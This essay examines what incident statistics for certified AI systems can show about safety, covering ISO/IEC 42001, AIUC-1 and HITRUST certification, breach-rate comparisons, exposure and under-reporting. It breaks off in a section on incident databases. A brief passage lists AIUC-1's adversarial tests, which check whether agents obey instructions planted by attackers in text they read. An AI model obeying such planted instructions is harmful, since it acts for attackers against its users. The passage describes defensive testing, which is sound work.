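# What incident statistics for certified AI systems can and cannot show about safety

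## AI certification and the claim that certified systems have fewer incidents

AI certification is a third party's statement that an organisation, or an AI system it runs, met a written standard when an examiner assessed it. The practice comes from older fields, such as hospital accreditation and the information security certificates that software companies show their customers. The first international standard for managing AI appeared only in December 2023, and a certificate specifically for AI agents followed in 2025. Both are voluntary, and companies pay for certification largely because corporate customers have begun to ask for proof that suppliers control their AI.

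Certifiers, insurers and governments have reasons to claim that certified AI systems have fewer incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though the exact definition depends on who is counting. Insurers that charge certificate holders less rely on some version of this claim, as do governments that want to make certification compulsory. The claim can be arithmetically correct and still mislead about safety. The count may leave out the incidents that matter, or nobody may have noticed them. The numbers may also be too small to show much, and the operators who applied for certificates may already have been more careful than others.

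### What the examiners look at

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs its AI. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation writes a "statement of applicability" saying which of them apply to it and why it excludes the others. The auditors work through this statement.

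*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the fixed sequence of audits from the perspective of the auditing firm Schellman. In stage 1, which takes a day or two, the auditors read the organisation's policies and its methods for assessing risk. In stage 2, usually 4 to 12 weeks later, they check records and meet with the responsible staff to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe. This stage lasts from three days to nine or more. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the first examination and is often based on samples, and a renewal audit is due before the certificate expires.

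ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine an organisation. They can check that a company has a procedure for testing its chatbot, but their job does not include measuring how often the chatbot misleads people. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian body that approves certifiers, reproduces the rules that certifiers must follow. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and certifiers must bind their clients not to imply that a product has been certified. A company that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" is therefore breaking the terms of its certificate, and a statistic about "certified AI systems" that draws on ISO/IEC 42001 holders describes certified organisations rather than certified systems.

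The assurance behind a certificate also depends on when it was issued. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42006 came roughly nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for those systems, and that certifiers sold certificates in the meantime under older, more general requirements. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, concludes that these early certificates carry different assurance from one issued today, but not that they are worthless.

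AIUC-1 concerns a particular AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. Its author is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup which, as Fortune (2025) reported, launched with $15 million to build insurance, auditing and certification for such agents. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) sets out the procedure, which takes most organisations four to eight weeks:

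1. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, documents and technical safeguards with the standard and look for gaps.
2. They help the company to close the gaps.
3. They test the agent in production with adversarial scenarios. The tests look for invented answers, leaks of data, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools, and obedience to instructions that an attacker has planted in the text the agent reads.
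4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

Schellman was the scheme's first auditor, and BSI, the British standards organisation, now audits operational controls for it too. Only AIUC can issue the certificate, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a vendor of AI customer-service agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

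The testing can be extensive. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which Limebear wrote for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, lists 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does. ElevenLabs' own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor decides which agent the auditors see, with which tools and data flows. A customer may be using a configuration that nobody examined. Certification also gives access to insurance that AIUC itself sells, which critics call a conflict of interest.

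The AI Security Certification from HITRUST, an American certifier of information security, covers the security of AI systems in use, not software that has yet to be installed. HITRUST lists 13 threats, among them poisoned training data and theft of the model, and derives up to 44 requirements from them. A system built on hand-written rules must meet at least 27 of these requirements, and one built on a generative model at least 41. An outside assessor examines the system, and HITRUST reviews a sample of the results before deciding whether to certify it. When the operator combines the AI assessment with one of HITRUST's general security assessments, the pass mark is an average score of 83 or 62, depending on the general assessment, so a system can pass with some weak controls. The combined certificate lasts one or two years, and the two-year version includes a check on a sample of requirements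 after the first year. In 2026 HITRUST also began to offer the AI certificate without a general assessment, as it announced in *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*.

HITRUST's specification explicitly names AI ethics, privacy and safety as separate risks that its certification does not cover. It defines safety as ensuring that the system does not harm individuals. An operator could therefore hold the certificate for a loan-approval model that discriminates by ethnicity. If somebody counted that discrimination as an incident, the count would include a harm that no HITRUST assessor had tried to prevent.

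Under both AIUC-1 and the HITRUST scheme, an operator can rely on work its suppliers have already done. HITRUST allows a company to use its AI provider's results, fully or partly, for 25 of the 44 requirements. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met. One of them, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified a voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

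Unlike these voluntary schemes, the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, and in many cases the provider carries it out itself. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

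### What anyone has published so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of incidents in AI systems that hold one of these certificates and in similar systems that do not. Certifiers have published other kinds of material.

HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* reports the nearest thing to an outcome figure, which is that 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments stayed free of breaches. HITRUST (2026) compares this with surveys in which more than 40% of organisations reported a breach. However, the figure describes HITRUST-certified computing environments in general, not the holders of its AI certificate. HITRUST also reviewed 4,761 articles about threats and concluded that the requirements of its AI certification cover over 97% of attackers' known techniques. This percentage measures how complete the requirements are, not how often certified systems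 are attacked or how often the attacks succeed.

AIUC has results from simulated attacks on AI agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the notes to a podcast interview about the company, explains that these results help insurers price risks for which historical losses are scarce or non-existent. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, so their interest in test data suggests that there are few records of real incidents. Test results are useful evidence of an agent's weaknesses, but the number of incidents in use also depends on how often anyone attacks the agent, what customers ask of it, and whether staff catch its mistakes in time, which tests cannot measure.

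The gap exists partly because the schemes are new. An outsider trying to fill it for ISO/IEC 42001 would also get stuck at the first step, listing the certificate holders. Tesseract Academy found that the international certificate database cannot be browsed, only searched by certificate number. Certifiers know who their clients are and see some evidence of harm, since the rules that NABCB reproduces require them to review complaints at every surveillance audit. But the same rules require them to keep most of what they learn about a client confidential.

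None of this is evidence against certification, but anyone who now claims that certified AI systems have fewer incidents has to argue from test results, experience in ordinary computer security, or the plausible idea that inspection does some good.

### An invented example

No real figures exist, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a certifier reviews one year of data on AI customer service agents. Of 500 certified agents, 5 (1%) had a reported serious incident, compared with 150 of 5,000 uncertified agents (3%). The certifier advertises "67% fewer incidents".

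Each agent in this example is a deployment, meaning one AI system used by one operator for one purpose. The certifier decides what counts as an incident. One certifier might count every wrong promise of a refund, while another might count only leaks of personal data. The words "reported" and "serious" in the example both narrow the count.

A count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. An agent that holds a million conversations a year has far more chances to go wrong than one that holds a thousand. Analysts divide incidents by exposure to get the incident rate, measuring exposure in a unit that suits the system, such as years of deployment, conversations or, for cars, miles.

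The rate ratio is the incident rate of certified deployments divided by that of uncertified deployments. A ratio below 1 means the certified group had a lower rate, and a ratio of 0.5 would be advertised as "50% fewer" incidents. The ratio does not show the base rate, which is how often incidents happen in the relevant population, certified or not. A fall from two incidents in ten deployments to one in ten gives the same ratio as a fall from two in a million to one in a million, but the first would matter far more to a customer.

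### Four readings of "fewer incidents"

The certifier's slogan can carry four different claims, and they need different evidence.

As a description, the claim that certified systems have fewer incidents means that people recorded fewer incidents per agent among the certified agents than among the others during that year. The invented example was set up to make this true. Read this way, the claim is about the past and about those 5,500 agents.

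On a predictive reading, the claim means that we should expect fewer incidents from a certified agent next year. An insurer needs this prediction to set a premium, and a buyer needs it to choose between two vendors, but neither has to know why the difference exists. Similarly, some American car insurers give young drivers a discount for good school grades, and they can do so profitably without believing that better grades prevent collisions. The prediction about certified agents will hold as long as the same sort of operator keeps seeking certificates. If a discount or a new purchasing rule attracts a different sort of operator, last year's figures may no longer predict next year's incidents.

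The causal claim is that certification prevents incidents. A regulator considering a mandate needs this claim to be true, because a mandate would reach operators who would never have applied voluntarily. If certified systems have fewer incidents only because careful companies apply and careless ones don't, compulsory certification would cost everyone money without reducing incidents. A buyer can move from the predictive claim to the causal one without noticing. Choosing a certified vendor over an uncertified one requires only that certification predict fewer incidents, but telling an existing vendor to get certified makes sense as a safety measure only if the process changes something.

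Certification may well lower the incident rate. Companies in the AIUC-1 process repair weaknesses before the final audit, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier must verify that a client has corrected any major failing before granting the certificate. The certification effect is the change in the true incident rate caused by becoming or staying certified. Estimating it requires working out what the same operators would have done without the certificate, and the 1% and 3% figures contain no information about that.

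The absolute reading of the claim is that certified systems are safe. A comparison of rates cannot support this, because one group can do better than another and still do badly. In the example, five certified agents still had serious incidents. Sellers of certified products do not defend the absolute reading when they write carefully. Fin, for example, tells customers that AIUC-1 is a point-in-time assessment and does not guarantee that an agent will always be secure, safe or reliable. But a member of the public who has never heard of the scheme could easily take a badge in a website's footer to mean that the product is safe. A bank or hospital deciding whether to deploy an agent at all also gets little help from the claim, because it needs to compare the expected number and severity of incidents with what happens when its own staff do the same work.

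## Checking what was counted, per what, and against whom

The first step in testing a claim of "fewer incidents" is to write down how somebody arrived at the number on each side of the comparison. That takes five entries:

- the event, meaning what had to happen before anyone counted an incident
- the unit, meaning what the percentage is a percentage of, such as AI agents, companies or insurance policies
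- the time window
- the exposure in that window
- the group itself, meaning which organisations are in it and how attractive they are to attackers

An assessor fills in the list twice, once for the certified group and once for the comparison group. Where the entries differ, some of the gap between the two rates may come from differences in counting. If the certifier's documents leave an entry blank, the assessor can ask the certifier about it.

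### HITRUST's breach-free rate

HITRUST's breach figure is a useful test case because HITRUST names the surveys it compares the figure with. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62% of certified environments reported no breach in 2025, which means 0.38% did. HITRUST compares this rate with four surveys and concludes that assurance of its kind "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". That is a causal claim, and the comparison is the main evidence for it.

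One of the four surveys comes from the British government. In DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025), the science and interior ministries put the share of businesses affected at 43%. The entries for the two figures look like this:

| | HITRUST's 0.38% | The UK survey's 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A security breach inside the certified environment that came to HITRUST's attention | Any breach or attack that the business noticed, including failed attempts |
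| Unit | One certified environment | One whole business |
| Window | Calendar year 2025 | The 12 months before an interview in August to December 2024 |
| Exposure | Not stated | 12 months per business |
| Group | Certificate holders, 90% of them in software, healthcare, business services and finance | A sample weighted to represent UK businesses |

Much of the gap comes from what was counted as an event. In the next edition of the survey, DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the share was again 43%, which the ministries explain includes attacks that never got past a company's defences. Of the affected businesses, 51% had experienced only phishing. Phishing here means that staff received fraudulent emails or were directed to fraudulent websites, so a company whose employee deleted a fake invoice could count as affected. The median cost of a business's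 most disruptive breach or attack was £0.

The same survey has narrower measures that come closer to what HITRUST counts. It found that 3% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing, and 1% said outsiders had gained access to their files or networks without permission. HITRUST's rate is about an eighth of the first figure and more than a third of the second. HITRUST quotes the words "breach or attack" when it lists the survey, but below the list it sums up all four surveys as showing "a breach rate of 40% or more across all companies".

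The units differ as well. A certified environment is the set of systems that the client and its assessor include in the examination. A company can certify the platform that holds its patient records, lose its payroll data through another system, and still count as breach-free. Clients taking HITRUST's two lighter certificates, e1 and i1, may also exclude suppliers. Among certifications that involved suppliers, 13.9% of e1 and 16.9% of i1 certifications excluded at least one. A breach at an excluded supplier might not be counted. The UK survey has no such boundary, because a fraudulent email to any employee counts.

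HITRUST (2025) itself described this measure too broadly in a blog post about the previous year's results, writing that only 0.59% of "organizations" with a certification had reported a "security incident". The 0.59% is the share of environments that reported a breach. One organisation can certify several environments, and security staff usually call many lesser events incidents too.

The time windows of the other three surveys are vaguer. As HITRUST describes them, KPMG asked security leaders at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and 40% reported a "recent" attack that led to a breach. Talker Research found that 43% of companies "have experienced" a breach, and Munich Re found that 47% "had been affected" by one. HITRUST gives no period for either, so a company might have counted a breach from 2016. The length of the window matters because, if every company had a 5% risk of a breach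 each year, about 40% would have had at least one after ten years.

HITRUST writes that "over the prior four years" only 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach. That figure is the simple average of the annual rates for 2022 to 2025 (0.64%, 0.64%, 0.59% and 0.38%), so it is a risk per year, though a reader could easily take it for the risk over four years. An environment that stayed certified throughout and faced those risks independently each year would have had about a 2.2% chance of at least one breach, roughly four times the published number.

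Correcting for company size, however, would probably make HITRUST's rate look better. In the newer UK survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. These very small firms dominate the overall figure because they make up most British businesses. HITRUST's clients are likely larger, so attackers probably target them more often than the average company in the survey.

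### How HITRUST learns of breaches, and what it leaves out

HITRUST describes three ways in which it finds out about a breach:

1. Clients have a contractual duty to notify HITRUST when they identify a breach in a certified environment.
2. One year into the two-year certificate, called r2, an outside assessor must look into whether the client has had a breach and report the answer to HITRUST.
3. HITRUST's staff monitor public sources for breaches that clients have not reported.

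This procedure is more definite than asking a sample of managers whether they remember a breach, and it should catch many of the large breaches. But the assessor's one-year check applies only to r2 certificates, which made up 66.2% of active certifications at the end of 2025. For the rest, the only sources on HITRUST's list are the client's own notice and the public record. All three sources can miss a breach that the client never notices.

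A changing mix of certificates could also help explain the rise from 99.36% to 99.62% breach-free, which HITRUST's chief executive writes "is not accidental". The e1, which covers 43 requirements against an average of 387 for the r2, accounted for 47.6% of new customers in 2023 and 67.7% in 2025. Newcomers with simpler systems, or with fewer outside checks for breaches, could lower the reported breach rate even if nobody's security improved. HITRUST could settle the matter by publishing the rate separately for each type of certificate.

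HITRUST gives percentages in its chapter on breach rates, but neither the number of environments nor the number of breaches. The 0.38% could stand for 4 breaches among about 1,050 environments or 38 among 10,000, and the first would be a much weaker basis for comparison. HITRUST also does not say whether an environment certified in November 2025 counts the same as one certified all year. If it does, some of the "breach-free" environments had only a few weeks in which to suffer a breach while certified. Dividing breaches by environment-years, the total time all environments spent certified, would remove this problem.

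HITRUST also quotes the 99.62% figure on the page promoting its AI security certificate, but gives no separate rate for AI-certified systems there or in the *Trust Report*'s chapter on AI. The chief executive's letter connects the figure to AI certification by saying that the AI programme uses "the same proven methodology". That is a reason to hope for similar results, but the AI certificate dates only from 2024 and concerns different threats. A buyer who wants to know how often AI-certified systems are breached would have to ask HITRUST how many such systems there are, how long each has been certified, and how many breaches they have had.

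### Trying other comparison groups

Besides the surveys, insurance data could also provide a base rate for breaches, since insurers count both claims and policies. The American state insurance regulators' association, NAIC, publishes such counts. Its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* lists 4,368,614 cyber policies in force in 2024 and nearly 50,000 claims. Insurers closed 9,941 claims with a payment and 28,555 without one.

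Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) uses data from a single insurer and covers more than 100,000 policyholders from 1 January to 31 December 2025, the same period as HITRUST's data. The overall claims frequency was 1.54%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

American healthcare offers a third base rate, because the law requires organisations to report breaches of patients' data. HITRUST notes that the government's public portal added 710 breaches in 2025, each affecting at least 500 people, but does not divide them by the number of organisations that could have had one. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the health-privacy law HIPAA, estimates that number at 1,822,600 in its *Supporting Statement for HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rules*. The total includes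 822,600 health plans, clearinghouses and care providers, and a round million "business associates" that handle patient data for them. The agency also gives the number of breach reports of all sizes for 2022, which was 64,592.

Each comparator leads to a different verdict on HITRUST's 0.38%:

| Comparator | Annual rate | HITRUST's 0.38% is |
|---|---|---|
| UK businesses with any breach or attack | 43% | 113 times lower |
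| US health breach reports of any size, per regulated organisation, 2022 | 3.5% | 9 times lower |
| Coalition claims frequency, 2025 | 1.54% | 4 times lower |
| US cyber-insurance claims per policy, 2024 | 1.1% | 3 times lower |
| US cyber-insurance claims closed with a payment, per policy, 2024 | 0.23% | 1.7 times higher |
| US health breaches affecting 500 or more people, per regulated organisation, 2025 | 0.039% | 10 times higher |

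The base rate differs by a factor of about 1,100 between the first and last rows of the table, while HITRUST's own number stays the same. An advertiser could choose the first row and a hostile journalist the last without either making an arithmetic error.

None of the comparators is right. An insurance claim is not the same event as a breach. Coalition found that 58% of claims involved either a hijacked email account or a payment diverted by criminals, neither of which has to involve a certified environment. Risk & Insurance reported a frequency of 0.32% for ransomware claims alone, slightly below HITRUST's overall rate. Company size matters here even more than in the UK survey, with a claims frequency of 1.21% for firms with revenue under $25 million and 5.72% for those above $100 million. HITRUST's rate is a third of the first figure and a fifteenth of the second.

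Policies are also an awkward unit because they differ in what they cover and when they pay. Of the policies that NAIC counts, 55.1% are endorsements, which add cyber cover to another policy. Another 3.3% are excess policies, which pay only when the loss exceeds the limit of the policy underneath, so a single attack can generate claims on several policies. The regulators' figures on closed claims and closure rates imply about 0.09 claims a year per 100 endorsements and 1.7 per 100 primary policies, which cover cyber risk on their own. HITRUST's rate is about four times the rate for endorsements and a quarter of the rate for primary policies.

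Insured companies are not typical either. Insurers look favourably on applicants that invest in security, so the companies they cover may be more careful than the rest. Some of them presumably hold HITRUST certificates, so the comparison group is not purely uncertified. The 0.23% figure for paid claims is also a minimum, because about 18% of the claims reported for 2024 were still open and insurers may yet pay some of them.

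The breach rate in the health data depends heavily on whether breaches affecting fewer than 500 people are counted. The HHS Office for Civil Rights received 626 reports of large breaches in 2022 and 63,966 of smaller ones, of which 61,642 affected fewer than ten people each. Including the smaller breaches raises the rate about a hundredfold. Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024* gives similar proportions for 2024, with 663 large breaches and 74,299 smaller ones. HITRUST does not say in its chapter on breach rates how many people a breach must affect to be counted, so readers cannot tell which of the two health rates better matches its definition.

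The denominator is also rough, because the agency took its figure of one million business associates from the low end of an older estimate of one to two million. The total also includes many small practices, and one with fewer than 500 patients could hardly have a breach that affects 500. A company that pays for a HITRUST certificate probably holds far more records than that, so a higher rate of large breaches among certificate holders would not show that they are careless. Each report covers one event, and one hospital can file dozens of small ones in a year, so the 3.5% means 3.5 reports per 100 organisations, not that 3.5% of organisations had a breach.

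HITRUST draws a different comparison from the health portal, reporting that none of the 50 largest breaches of 2025 occurred in a certified environment. How strong this evidence is depends on what share of the organisations at risk were certified, which HITRUST does not give. If the share was 1% and certification made no difference, there would still be about a 60% chance of finding no certified environment among the 50. If it was 10%, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, and the result would be strong evidence that certified environments differ from others in some way.

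Coalition's data are probably the least bad of these comparators, since they cover the same calendar year and mostly concern attacks that somebody thought costly enough to report to an insurer. Based on these data, "a hundred times safer" looks far too generous. A gap of three or four times is more plausible, or a larger one if HITRUST's clients are mostly big companies. Much of even that smaller gap may come from the difference in units. If a typical client certifies only one of its several systems, breaches in the others would appear in an insurer's figures but not in HITRUST's.

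The right comparison group would be uncertified environments of similar size, in the same industries and holding similar data, whose operators had the same duty to report the same kind of breach in the same year. HITRUST cannot assemble such a group from its own records, because its contracts bind only its clients, and it acknowledges that no central repository of breaches exists. HITRUST learned of breaches in 0.38% of certified environments in 2025, but without such a repository, the rate for similar uncertified environments remains unknown.

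### Adding exposure to the invented example

The invented comparison of customer service agents avoids most of these mismatches because both sides use the same event ("a reported serious incident"), unit (one agent) and window (one year). It still doesn't account for exposure. The certifier who advertised "67% fewer incidents" divided the incidents by the number of agents without adjusting for how busy they were.

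Suppose that the 500 certified agents held 250 million conversations during the year and the 5,000 uncertified agents held 5,000 million. Suppose also that each affected agent had exactly one incident. The rates per million conversations are then:

- certified: 5 incidents ÷ 250 million conversations = 0.02 per million
- uncertified: 150 incidents ÷ 5,000 million conversations = 0.03 per million

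The rate ratio per conversation is 0.02 ÷ 0.03, or about 0.67, so "67% fewer" becomes 33% fewer. The incidents are the same, but the certified agents had half as many conversations each (500,000 against a million) and so half as many opportunities to go wrong.

Conversations are a better denominator for some incidents than for others. They suit incidents that arise while talking to a customer, such as a false promise of a refund, because each conversation is another chance for the agent to make one. The number of conversations has little effect on whether a thief steals the customer database through a badly configured connection, so years of deployment would be a more sensible denominator for that kind of incident. A certifier that counts both kinds together should separate them and divide each by its own exposure. Conversations also vary in risk. An agent that only tells people when a shop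 opens can hold millions of them without much risk, while one that moves money between accounts can do serious damage in a few. If the certified agents in the example mostly do the first kind of work, dividing by conversations makes their record look better than it should.

The certifier also has to assign incidents and exposure by the same rule. If an agent receives its certificate in October, its conversations from January to September belong with the uncertified group, and so do any incidents in those months. If the certifier credits the whole year's conversations to the certified group but counts only the incidents after certification, the certified rate comes out too low. This mistake is easy to make when one department keeps the list of certificate holders and another collects the incident reports, and a reader who sees only the final rate has no way to spot it.

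## Failures that nobody detects or reports

The certifier in the invented example heard about five serious incidents among the certified agents. The real number could be higher, because a failure can be missed at several points before it is counted.

Suppose an airline's AI agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to claim a refund, when the real limit is 30. She misses the deadline and loses $400. Four things then have to happen:

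1. Someone has to notice. The customer may conclude that she misread the rules, or decide that $400 is not worth an argument.
2. Someone has to link the loss to the AI. The employee who handles her complaint may write "customer misinformed" without checking whether a colleague or the agent gave her the wrong date.
3. Someone has to report it. A manager may find it easier to pay the $400 and close the case.
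4. Whoever compiles the statistic has to count it. The certifier may decide that a loss of $400 is not "serious".

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public incident databases. It adds a step in which somebody records the harm and the record survives. For example, an operator that deletes its chat logs after a month may be unable to establish later what its agent said.

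The detection share is the fraction of real incidents that get through every step. It can be low even when no single step looks bad. If each of the four steps above lets through 80% of the incidents that reach it, only 41% of all incidents reach the statistic.

Recorded incidents are also not typical of the rest. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking people to reach a database most easily. By contrast, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant has the resources to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

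### How detection changes the rate ratio

The recorded incident rate of each group is its true rate multiplied by its detection share. Dividing one group's recorded rate by the other's gives:

observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × (detection share of the certified ÷ detection share of the uncertified)

If the two shares are equal, they cancel out and the ratio is right, even if both are only 5% and the real number of incidents is twenty times the recorded number. If the shares differ, the ratio is wrong.

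In the invented example, the rate ratio per conversation was 0.67. Here is what it would mean under two assumptions about detection:

| Detection share, certified | Detection share, uncertified | Real incidents, certified | Real incidents, uncertified | True rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | about 8 | 500 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 50% | 20 | 300 | 1.33 |

In the first row, certified agents have a third of the incident rate of uncertified ones, and the certifier is understating the benefit of certification. In the second row, their rate is a third higher than that of uncertified agents. The certifier would have the same data in both cases, with 5 recorded incidents in one group and 150 in the other.

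The formula assumes that every recorded incident is a real AI failure. If customers blame the AI for employees' mistakes, the recorded rate includes false alarms, which analysts have to remove before applying the formula.

### How much hospitals miss

No one appears to have measured what share of failures is detected in certified and uncertified AI systems. Researchers have studied this for longer in hospitals, because they can search patients' files for harm that nobody reported.

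*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding injuries caused by medical care in the same 795 patients. The patients were a random sample of adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. In the most thorough method, trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, searched each patient's file for "triggers" such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether care had injured the patient, and a physician checked their conclusions.

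The three methods found 393 injuries in total. Record review found 354, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems found 4, or about 1%. At one hospital, a separate team went through everything on file about the same patients to check what share of the injured patients each method had identified. Record review had identified 94.9% and the voluntary system none.

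Classen and colleagues chose these hospitals because their safety programmes were well established and had won outside recognition. The results may not be typical of other hospitals, but a low share is not unusual. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review, which concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of what trigger-based review finds.

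The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has done similar work on a national sample of patients in Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that 14% of harm events reached hospitals' reporting systems. Staff had not regarded another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Most of the unreported events were therefore missed because staff did not think they counted as incidents, not because staff forgot or concealed them.

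According to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*, staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that a count restricted to "serious" incidents is nearly complete.

The inspector general later repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the new study found 299 harm events among 770 patients and obtained survey answers from 154 hospitals about 266 of the events. The hospitals had not captured 49% of these events, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* again attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. The share of events captured was about 35%, compared with 14% in the first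 study, but this may not be an improvement because the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other surveillance systems.

Few of the captured events went any further. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed them to the outside authorities:

| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Inspectors found the event and obtained a hospital's answer about it | 266 |
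| The hospital had captured it | 94 |
| Rules required the hospital to report the captured event to an outside authority | 15 |
| The hospital reported it | 5 |

A government that relied on these reports would have known of about 2% of the harm. Enforcing the reporting rules would have raised the number of reported events from 5 to 15, but it could not have revealed the events that hospitals never captured. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, which covered patients discharged ten years earlier, also concluded that most unreported events went unreported because the hospital had not identified them.

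Accreditation did not close the reporting gap. In the 2012 study, hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that they do not examine how a hospital collects its incident reports unless they find signs of a problem. An AI certifier that accepts its clients' incident logs without checking how they were collected would also miss failures that the logs leave out.

### Why certification can raise or lower the detection share

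A certified operator may find more failures because it looks harder for them. If a standard requires it to log conversations, review a sample of them and give customers a way to complain, it will find failures that a less organised competitor never hears about. The certificate may also come with a duty to report, as HITRUST's does for breaches. Insurance can have a similar effect, since an operator claiming for a loss has to tell its insurer what happened.

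A good organisation can appear unsafe because it searches harder for failures and so finds more of them. After surgery, some patients develop blood clots in their veins, and doctors find more of these clots when they order more scans. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, using Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. In the quarter of hospitals that scanned least, doctors ordered 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients. In the quarter that scanned most, they ordered 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000 patients.

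Some of this difference may be real, since doctors scan more when more patients have symptoms. The clot rates are adjusted for patients' risk, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. However, Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on signs of quality, including size and number of accreditations. The top-scoring quarter followed the guidelines for preventing clots slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital by its published clot rate could easily have picked one that did less to prevent and detect clots.

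*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that AI companies that invest more in detection find more violations on their own platforms. If certified operators invest more in detection, the recorded ratio understates how well they do.

Certification can also reduce the share of failures that get reported. If reporting a failure can lead to a suspension or an extra audit, an operator that advertises its certificate has a reason to record the failure as an ordinary complaint. Certifiers can weaken this incentive by suspending clients for hiding incidents rather than for having them. But certifiers also have a conflict of interest, because every incident they record among their clients weakens their own advertising.

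Users may also check a certified system less carefully. *Certified But Imperfect* tested this in an online experiment in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, participants trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (average scores of 3.53 and 3.19). They were also less vigilant towards the certified system (3.67 against 3.87).

These differences faded after participants had worked with the system, and its actual reliability then mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust. Certification also had a benefit, because participants with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified.

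This is fairly weak evidence that certificates hide failures. Vigilance differed by only about 5%, and participants answered before using the system, so the scores don't measure how many errors anyone missed. The effect may matter more for systems that people rarely use. A laboratory technician who uses an AI tool every day will soon learn how reliable it is, but someone who asks an airline's AI agent about a refund once a year may continue to rely on a first impression.

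Whether a label raises trust may depend on how much people trust the organisation behind it. *Beyond Black Boxes* found in three studies that a simple certification label increased trust in AI and the intention to use it, but neither measures how carefully people check the results.

Fear of losing the certificate could have a much larger effect than the small drop in vigilance, but there seem to be no data on it for AI. An assessor can at least check the certifier's contract for what happens to a client that reports an incident.

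### What public databases contain

A certifier has no contract with uncertified operators, so it would probably have to look for their incidents in public records. Three databases collect AI incidents from around the world, and all of them depend mainly on news reports.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly submit articles they happen to have read. Human editors sort these into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in it, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated, with language models picking out relevant stories from a news service. They had identified 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which could have led to harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, drew 1,478 entries from a third collection,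 the AIAAIC Repository.

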